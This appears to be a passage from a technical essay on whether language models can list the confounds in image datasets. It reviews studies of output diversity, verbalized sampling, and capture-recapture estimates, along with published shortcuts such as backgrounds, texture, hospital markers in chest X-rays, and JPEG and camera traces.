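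The examples used in supervised fine-tuning may matter a good deal. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) note in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that other researchers traced a recurring story pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data that one open model was trained on after its basic training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers, and some models give answers that are more varied than the data they should match. Each model therefore has to be tested to find out whether its lists of confounds are too narrow.

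### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They argue that when the user asks for one joke, a model with mode collapse gives the most typical joke. When the user asks for a distribution of jokes, the most typical response is a distribution, which should resemble the one the base model learned.

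When researchers repeatedly asked models to name an American state, the models kept answering California or Texas. The researchers then asked for states with probabilities, averaged the results of ten trials, and compared them with how often each state occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The two distributions were close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet (0 would mean they were identical).

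The test most similar to asking for a list of proposals used 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers. When each method produced 100 answers, verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers than direct requests or plain lists did, and nearly all its answers were correct. In creative writing, its outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

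A designer who wants confounds already asks for a list, so it matters more how verbalized sampling compares with plain lists than with direct requests. In one study, people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 when the model wrote a list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 with the same three methods, so most of their improvement came from verbalized sampling.

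*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit. It compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% with the plain request and 89.3% with the original prompt. A variant that asked for probabilities in the user's message instead of the system prompt did better than the original, covering 87.2% with GPT-4o and 93.8% with Llama. The wording and placement of the request seem to matter at least as much as asking for probabilities.

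Both results favour requesting one long list over making many separate requests for one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that models can describe a distribution in a single answer but fail to reproduce it when they give one answer at a time, and it attributes this failure to sampling rather than to a lack of knowledge.

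The result for American states also suggests that verbalized sampling, even if it worked perfectly, would only bring a model's answers back to the proportions in its training text. That would remove salience bias but leave frequency bias unchanged. When the training text discusses confounds, it presumably mentions backgrounds and textures often, so a model that sampled from it faithfully would still name them often.

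Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, and diversity rose as the threshold fell. This version is more promising for obscure artifacts because it aims at answers that are rare in the text. But a model could answer their factual questions without reasoning, so improbable confounds may not be correct as often as improbable states.

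Banning the famous answers can lead models to overuse others. In a study of 20 language models and 44,782 stories, Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most overused names for fictional characters, such as Elara, and the models began to overuse other names. The ban also more than halved the share of names that appear in official name registers, so the models were inventing more names. A designer who forbids "background" and "texture" might likewise get the next most typical confounds, or some that do not exist.

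Their own method worked better. It writes the story with blanks for the names, asks for several sets of names through verbalized sampling, and favours sets whose names are rare in a running count of those already used. The probability that two characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4% on average. Most of the reduction came from the blanks and the verbalized sampling, before the count had any influence. A similar count would be easy to keep for confounds, but a confound has to be real, so it can't be chosen for rarity alone as a character's name can.

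### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, cast doubt on combining lists from several models as a remedy for one model's repeated answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, 15.2% of which involved brainstorming or ideas. They then examined more than 70 models' answers to 100 of the requests, and the main paper covers 25 of those models.

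Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

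Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models from the same family gave an identical motto for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. The researchers also tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens according to the model's confidence. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

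The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers from 25 models formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### What the reanalysis disputes

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They gave 15 newer models a nearly identical request for a time metaphor, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They also had 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models labeled this way, using data that Jiang and colleagues had shared.

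The answers contained one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two groups. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers and was not the second most common comparison. This was not visible in the plot because two dimensions captured at most 41% of the variation in the reanalysis's data. Time was also a favourable example for the original study, since it was among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

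Schaeffer and colleagues also replaced the random pairs used for comparison with pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests even if they express different ideas. The median similarity of the new pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-request pairs in the original study. A shared topic and format therefore don't explain all of the similarity in the original study, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea.

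The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models' answers never overlapped, the 50 most similar answers would come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, they would come from about 22. Eight lies between these, and nobody has worked out what number to expect from models with a healthy diversity. Neither team had a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

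Schaeffer and colleagues' third objection is to the proposed remedy. They quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding from the min-p result that solutions are needed in training. Min-p is poor evidence for that, because a reanalysis of its developers' human evaluations found no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested five rewordings of the request, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. All five made the embeddings more varied. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

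The number of ideas hardly changed, however. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the effective number of ideas, which is how many equally common ideas would give the same spread. It rose from 3.34 to at most 3.99, which was not a statistically significant increase. The rewordings also roughly doubled the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify, which makes both results less certain. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports more discouraging results for simple remedies. In its tests on book reviews and computer code, changing the sampling or the prompt was not enough to restore diversity.

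Some of the disagreement is about wording. The objections are weaker against another version of the Hivemind paper, which makes softer claims than those Schaeffer and colleagues quote. That version describes the time metaphors as "two visually prominent regions" in the plot, warns that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline, and treats changes to both sampling and training as part of the solution.

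The reanalysis is the better guide to what the measurements mean, but both studies found that one answer crowds out the rare ones. For a designer who wants a list of proposals, that matters more than whether the rare answers form a second group. The newer models' answers were also about as similar to one another as those in the original study, with an average similarity of 0.805. If confounds behave like metaphors, most requests will return the same few, and rewording will change how often they appear more than it adds new ones.

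The rare metaphors do suggest that longer lists help. In the new data, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors although the request was for one. Of the 37 comparisons the labelling model identified, 26 appeared only in those lists.

Neither study asked for confounds, which can be wrong in a way that a metaphor for time cannot. A test that did ask for them could count the distinct confounds on each list, which would avoid the argument over similarity.

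### Forty confounds and two lists that agree

Agreement between lists can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a dataset has 40 real confounds, 10 famous and 30 obscure. Whenever a designer asks, a model names each famous one with probability 0.9 and each obscure one with probability 0.05. It never names a false confound, and each request is independent of the others.

One list then contains 10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.05 = 10.5 confounds on average. A famous confound appears on both of two lists with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and an obscure one with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The lists therefore share about 8.2 confounds, or 78% of each list. A designer might well take this overlap as a sign that little is missing.

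Capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of animal populations, turns that impression into a number. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. The estimate is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both. For the two lists, this gives 10.5 × 10.5 / 8.175, or about 13.5. Together the lists contain 12.8 different confounds, so the designer would conclude that less than one is missing. In fact 27 are.

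The method fails because it assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. If the model named all 40 confounds with the same probability, and its lists still had 10.5 items, two lists would share only about 2.8 and the estimate would be 40. With unequal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the estimate based on average list sizes and overlap is

(Σ pᵢ)² / Σ pᵢ²,

which is always below the true number. In effect, it counts the confounds that are easy to name and ignores most of the others.

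Repeating the request helps if the obscure confounds have a reasonable chance of appearing. The table gives the average number of different confounds after a given number of requests, when the model names each obscure one with probability 0.05 or 0.005.

| Requests | Confounds found (obscure ones at 0.05) | Confounds found (obscure ones at 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
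| 5 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 29.2 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 39.8 | 21.8 |

If each obscure confound has the higher probability of being named, twenty requests turn up about 29 of the 40 confounds. At the lower probability, they turn up about 13. Finding 90% of the obscure confounds takes about 45 requests at the higher probability and 460 at the lower. The designer can't easily tell from the first two lists which probability applies, because they look much the same either way.

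Confounds that appear only once are a better sign that the search is incomplete than the overlap between lists is. At the higher probability, about 11 of the 29 confounds found in twenty requests appear on only one list, which suggests that more requests would find more. At the lower probability, the designer sees ten confounds about 18 times each and roughly three others once each, so the search looks nearly complete even though 27 confounds are still missing.

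Asking a second model helps only if it tends to name different confounds, which is doubtful when both models were trained on text with similar gaps. Suppose that, for each confound, the second model has a 50% chance of matching the first, naming or omitting it as the first did, and otherwise names it with the usual probability. Both lists still average 10.5 items, but they now share about 9.3, and the estimated total falls from 13.5 to 11.8. A designer who treats the models' agreement as independent confirmation therefore gets a less accurate estimate, because some of that agreement comes from what the models have in common.

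False entries raise the estimate instead. If each list also contained five false confounds that never recurred, the lists would have 15.5 items each and still share 8.2. The estimate would rise to about 29, which is closer to 40 only because the method would be counting errors as evidence of undiscovered confounds. Someone has to remove the false entries before the overlap is informative, and even then, a large overlap does not show that the lists are complete.

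### Why a short list can look complete

The designer may also fail to notice that a list is short. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the reasons a car might not start into branches such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system. One version had seven main branches, the last being "all other problems".

A group of experienced mechanics saw this full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches. Cars still fail in those ways, so the second group should have counted those cases under "all other problems". But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were largely insensitive to what the tree left out.

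In a later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compared three possible explanations. People might trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or fail to think of the missing causes. To separate these explanations, the researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was and separately observed how people generated and sorted causes. They concluded that what comes to mind was a broad source of error, and that uncertainty about the categories added to it.

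A proposal list may affect a designer in the same way. Headings for backgrounds, lighting and camera angle may remind the designer of more examples of those, but not of the script that resized one hospital's images. An entry for "other artifacts" would not help much, since the mechanics had an equivalent branch and underused it. It is probably safer for designers to write down the steps of their own pipeline before reading the model's list, and then check which steps the list leaves out.

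## Famous shortcuts and obscure artifacts in the published record

A language model learns about confounds largely from what people have written about them, and that literature is uneven. A few shortcuts have names, standard experiments and tested remedies, and have been described many times. Other artifacts are covered only in a paragraph of a paper about something else, or had no paper until years after the data came into use.

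### Image backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. Models they trained only on backgrounds, with the object blacked out or covered over, classified 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

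The researchers then cut objects out and pasted them onto other backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one. Accuracy was 6–14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds in models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13–22 points lower in models trained on the nine classes alone. For 87.5% of objects, some background made a model name the background's class. The researchers deliberately searched for the worst case, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary photographs.

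Xiao and colleagues also tested a remedy that was in effect domain randomization of the background. On images with random backgrounds, a model trained on such images was 17.3 points more accurate than the ordinary model. The model trained on random backgrounds classified only about 15% of images correctly from the background alone, and it lost some accuracy on unedited photographs. Papers like this one pair the name of a confound with the instruction to vary it, which is what a designer asks a language model for. The subject was already familiar, since Xiao and colleagues cite seven earlier works on classifiers' use of backgrounds, the first from 2007.

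### Texture, and a later challenge

The standard study of texture bias is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used software that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual kind of image classifier. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a common CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time. These figures exclude answers that matched neither, which were common because some pictures were hard for both people and networks.

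The remedy was again randomization. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly selected paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets of images, and then on the ordinary photographs alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

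Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the texture in the conflicting pictures also carried colour and fragments of shape, and filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture. When the researchers cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

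The comparison is not quite even. The researchers found that a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A milder treatment tends to cause a smaller loss whatever a network relies on, so the study weakens the original claim more than it establishes the opposite one.

Burgert and colleagues also found that models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A list of confounds that puts texture near the top for every task would therefore be wrong for some tasks, even if Geirhos and colleagues were right about ImageNet. But the original claim has circulated for much longer than these findings, and Burgert and colleagues say it has shaped much of the discussion of what networks use.

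### Hospital markers

The metal token comes from a study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, published in its final version as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

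A pneumonia classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the new Mount Sinai and NIH images.

To isolate the cause, the researchers drew new training groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the classifier scored 0.739 on images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from the same hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection contained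 only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the experiment is good evidence that the unequal rates made the classifier perform worse there.

Identifying the hospital did not require the token. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in image processing or compression may be responsible. A language model that has learned only "hospitals use metal tokens" from this paper has missed the less visible signals that also identify the hospital.

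COVID-19 produced a more extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined classifiers like those many teams had built early in the pandemic, often using X-rays of infected patients from one source and of other people from another. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. A classifier can then succeed by recognizing which dataset an image belongs to, without learning anything about the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built a model representative of those in dozens of studies and made hundreds of slightly different versions, which performed worse on new datasets.

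A good result at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model is safe either. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) warned in their preprint that some shortcuts may work just as well elsewhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier may learn to detect the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the classifier could do well in every external test and still miss patients who have not been treated yet.

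### The tanks in the forest

One of the most familiar examples in the field may never have happened. In the usual story, the army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does well in testing but has learned to detect the weather, because the photographers took the pictures with tanks on one sort of day and those without on another. In Fraser's (1998) version, the scientists locked some of the photographs in a vault for a final test, and the network classified those correctly too. This detail is technically plausible, since photographs from the same two days would show the same difference in weather.

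*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the tank story probably never happened. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, an online discussion, found no printed version earlier than a 1992 essay, "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do". That essay already calls the story a "legend" and places it in the early days of the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s. *Detecting Tanks* rejects a widely reused dataset as the possible origin because the story was in print too early.

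People who claim to remember how the tank story began disagree. One says that he heard a talk on detecting tanks and suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. If so, the story began as an untested objection. In another version, the cause was a difference in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film, not the weather.

Each retelling of the story adds another document connecting neural networks with weather to what a language model can learn from, and so does each article that debunks it. Language models generally recall a connection better when more documents contain it, whether those documents report an experiment or repeat an anecdote. Varying the weather is still reasonable for an outdoor camera, and it protects the camera's model equally well if the idea came from a legend. But the story should not affect a designer's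 decision about whether weather deserves more effort than compression.

### An inverted archive and a lenient labelling rule

The paper that made the metal token famous also describes artifacts that would be much harder to guess. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right for all 6,254 test images. They found the reason only afterwards, by looking through images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white, and those images also carried distinctive text.

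This mattered because the labels recorded pneumonia in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. A classifier trained and used only at this hospital would still have had a confound, even with no differences between hospitals to account for. A list of proposed confounds that included "scanner manufacturer" would have been close, but the inversion was specific to how one archive stored one manufacturer's images.

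The same study contains an annotation artifact. Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia was about thirty times the NIH's, and Zech and colleagues give two reasons. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images was also more lenient, counting a report as positive when the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The researchers believe either reason could produce a large difference, but they did not separate their effects.

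A difference in labelling rules can by itself make the hospital predict the label. Suppose two hospitals have equally ill patients, and at each, 5% of reports describe definite pneumonia and another 25% call it possible. If one hospital's program counts both kinds of report and the other's counts only the definite ones, the recorded rates are 30% and 5%, even though the hospital has no connection with the disease.

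Editing the images to hide their origin would stop a classifier from using that difference, but nearly identical X-rays would still have different labels. Equalizing the recorded rates would not fix the labels either, because in the balanced experiment by Zech and colleagues, a positive label at Mount Sinai could still mean only that a radiologist had raised the possibility. Fixing them requires relabelling the reports by one rule. A designer who asks a language model what to vary in the images is unlikely to hear about this problem, since the labelling rule is not part of the image.

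### Camera and compression traces

Cameras and image files leave subtler marks. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for them in 47 image encoders. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, which other programs use to classify the image or search for similar ones. Some had learned from class labels, some from images alone, and some, including the widely used CLIP models, from matching images with captions.

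To study the data pipeline, the researchers processed photographs with randomly assigned settings. They used six combinations of JPEG quality and colour storage, and also varied the sharpening, the size and the method of resizing. Many of these changes are invisible to people. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the embedding. With the best caption-trained encoders, it identified the JPEG setting of ImageNet photographs more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. It also exceeded 80% for sharpening and size, compared with 33% by chance.

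Nobody can change the camera after taking a picture, so the researchers had to test sensors differently. They downloaded 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their recorded camera settings. An encoder might infer a long lens from a bird in the picture, so they covered 95% of each image, leaving only the edges. Using only the edges, the classifier identified the camera's manufacturer correctly more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. Accuracy was higher without the covering, which suggests that subjects and camera settings are correlated in real photographs.

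Such traces can change how a system classifies the content of an image. In one test, the researchers classified each photograph by the labels of the images most similar to it. Accuracy shifted considerably for some encoders when all images of the correct class shared the photograph's JPEG setting and all others had a different one, or the reverse. When the settings were random, accuracy was only slightly below normal. The encoders still carried the traces, but these did little harm once they were no longer correlated with the class, which is the condition domain randomization tries to create.

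To test the effect of camera type, researchers photographed 730 objects or scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find the other picture of the same object or scene. One nearly perfect encoder fell below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the picture it had to match.

Ramos and colleagues could not identify the cause with certainty. Encoders trained only on images were the least sensitive, and their training had included heavy random changes to colour and sharpness. Adding such changes to the training of a caption-based encoder greatly reduced the processing traces and reduced the camera traces less consistently. However, the caption-trained SigLIP encoders had weaker JPEG traces than others even without such changes in training.

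### Measuring an association with Cramér's V

In a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed that encoders learn these traces because the traces are confounds in the training data. If photographs of some subjects tend to have a particular compression setting, the setting helps predict the subject. They measured how closely the two are associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association between two sets of categories to 1 for the strongest possible.

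Take 1,000 scans, half from each of two scanners.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Scanner B | 200 | 300 | 500 |

If the scanner and the label were unrelated, one would expect 250 scans in each of the four cells. The statistic χ² adds up the squared differences between observed (O) and expected (E) counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 4 × 50² / 250 = 40.

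Cramér's V then adjusts for the number of scans n and the size of the table, where r and c are its numbers of rows and columns:

V = √(χ² / (n × (min(r, c) − 1))) = √(40 / 1,000) = 0.2.

Calling every scan from A positive and every scan from B negative would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. V does not show why a scan's source and label are associated, or whether a trained model uses that association.

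V is 0.40 for the invented Hospitals A and B, which have 300 and 10 cases of pneumonia in 1,000 X-ray images each. It is about 0.49 for the real Mount Sinai and NIH collections. For the wards and the emergency department at Mount Sinai, it is only about 0.04, even though their pneumonia rates differ by eight percentage points and a network could tell the two sources apart perfectly. V is low there partly because more than nine tenths of the images came from the wards. A confound that a designer would want to know about can therefore have a small V, so screening recorded fields for association may miss it.

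Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 between JPEG settings and image classes in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. They call the values low and hard to interpret, and rely only on the comparison between them. Even unrelated categories produce a V above zero by chance, roughly equal to the square root of the ratio of classes to images. This chance value is about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million training images, and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14.2 million images in some 21,800 classes. If the researchers used the plain formula, which doesn't correct for chance, removing the chance part would leave about 0.038 and 0.054, and ImageNet-21k would still have the higher value.

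An average over many classes can also hide a strong association in a few. If two of the 1,000 classes each had their own compression setting, and the setting were random for all the others, V would be only about 0.045 before any contribution from chance. A classifier could still recognize those two classes quite well from their compression.

Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k carried more of these traces than encoders trained on ImageNet-1k, and the traces interfered more with their classification. This fits the hypothesis, but the two datasets also differ in size and number of classes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

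### Recompressing ImageNet

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted the confound themselves. They combined eleven levels of quality with two ways of storing colour to define 22 JPEG settings, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using the setting of its class with probability p and a random setting otherwise, so V is roughly equal to p. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data and compared the results.

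At p = 0, a linear classifier could recover the JPEG setting from the network's embeddings only slightly better than by guessing. It did better with embeddings from a network trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that the original contains a real association. As p rose, the setting became easier to recover and disturbed classification more. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed at low values of p but dropped at high ones. Accuracy rose instead on test images recompressed like the training images, so a team that tested only on data from its own pipeline would have mistaken the growing shortcut for an improvement.

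Only the JPEG settings were correlated with the classes, but the networks also became better at encoding an image's resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture. Stojnić and colleagues infer that the networks learned to use fine pixel patterns in general. They obtained similar results with two other networks, and when they resized the images instead of recompressing them.

For cameras, the researchers used LAION, a collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of the images had recorded camera settings, and software sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand further from the game. The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. One was a random sample, in which the link between topic and camera settings had a V of 0.255. They selected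 the other two to strengthen the link (V = 0.396) or weaken it (V = 0.166).

Networks trained on the subset with the strongest link were the most easily misled by camera type and classified ordinary images least accurately. Networks trained on the subset with the weakest link classified best and tended to be misled less. The strength of the link was less clearly related to how well camera settings could be recovered from the embeddings. The selection also changed which images each subset contained, so this experiment is less well controlled than the recompression experiment.

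The researchers also trained networks on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved with the same JPEG setting. These networks were about as sensitive to compression as those trained on real photographs, possibly because the generator had reproduced traces from its own training data. A designer who replaces photographs with generated images may therefore keep the old confounds.

### Reducing one trace and weakening others

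Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on the original ImageNet. The first added random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale during training. The second adjusted the trained network's embeddings without changing the network. For this, they trained a small classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the adjusted embedding, and trained the adjustment to make those predictions as poor as possible while keeping the embedding close to the original.

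The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. The first column of figures is ordinary classification accuracy in percent. The other columns give the difference in performance, in percentage points, between a test where the trace helped and one where it hurt, so lower is better.

| Remedy | Accuracy | JPEG | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Changes during training | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
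| Adjustment afterwards | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The adjustment used only JPEG settings, but it nearly halved the effect of resizing and reduced the effect of camera type by about a third. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which reducing one bias made others worse. The difference may arise because compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine patterns in the pixels, so a network that stops using one kind will tend to stop using the others. A network that can no longer use the background may instead rely on something unrelated.

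Accuracy fell by about one point with either remedy and by 1.7 points with both. But when the researchers adjusted a range of publicly released encoders, accuracy held steady or improved slightly. In many cases, the adjustment also improved accuracy on altered images such as sketches and corrupted photographs.

This result makes omissions from a proposal list somewhat less serious. A designer who randomizes compression because a language model suggested it may get partial protection against resizing and camera differences that the list left out. For the same reason, a broad item such as "image compression" may be more useful than a very specific one. But the protection presumably depends on how physically similar the traces are, and there is no reason to expect it to extend to a lenient labelling rule.

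### What never reaches the record

Citation counts are an imperfect way to compare the famous and obscure studies, because the texture study came out seven years before the first of the two on camera traces. They also cover only papers, while a language model learns from course notes, news and forum posts as well. Papers on obscure artifacts also add to the fame of the well-known shortcuts. *Invisible Shortcuts* mentions backgrounds, texture and watermarks before it turns to compression, whereas the 2018 texture paper came too early to mention *Invisible Shortcuts*.

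How obscure a confound is also depends on the date. Texture was a surprising explanation in 2018 but soon became a standard one, and camera traces may become one too. A language model whose training text ends in 2024 cannot have learned about the two studies of camera and JPEG traces, while a later model may answer as if the problem were obvious. Any comparison of proposal lists therefore has to account for each model's training cutoff.

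A more basic problem is that every artifact described here is one that somebody noticed and published. ImageNet's photographs carried their compression settings from the start, but more than fifteen years passed before Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between those settings and the classes. They could do so because the data are public and anyone can read the settings from the files. Neither is true of a private archive with no record of which script processed which image. Zech and colleagues had three large collections and a clear suspicion, but they still list as their main limitation that they could not fully assess what else distinguished the hospitals.

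Published cases are therefore likely to be easier to name than unpublished ones. A test that takes its obscure artifacts from papers will probably overstate how well language models name such artifacts. Planted confounds avoid this bias because nobody has to discover them first.

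## What language models say about confounders in medical studies

Epidemiologists have to decide which confounders matter in any study that is not a randomized experiment. If the people who take a drug are also richer, their wealth may explain why they live longer. Wealth is then a confounder of the association between the exposure (taking the drug) and the outcome (survival). *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls the search for a sufficient set of confounders the most basic way to avoid bias from confounding. Few image archives come with a list of confounders, but experts in epidemiology publish the sets they choose, so researchers can compare a language model's answers with them.

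The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. Most medical confounders are facts about patients, which medical journals discuss at much greater length than the scanner and script details behind obscure artifacts.

### The Coronary Drug Project

Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, used a trial that tested drugs on men who had survived a heart attack and ran from 1965 to 1985. In the placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills as instructed and men who did not. A placebo has no active ingredient, so the gap was probably due to other differences between these men. In 1980, the trial's researchers adjusted for the confounders they had chosen, which reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later analyses by Murray and a colleague, with better statistical methods and a better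 choice of confounders, reduced it to 2.5 points.

Three published studies, from 1980, 2016 and 2024, each list confounders for this question. Murray co-wrote the 2016 and 2024 studies as well as the test, so the test partly measures agreement with Murray. Huntington-Klein and Murray added 60 variables that the trial had recorded but that were very unlikely to be confounders. They report 172 candidates in all, but their appendix lists only 130 distinct ones, so they presumably counted some variables separately at different time points.

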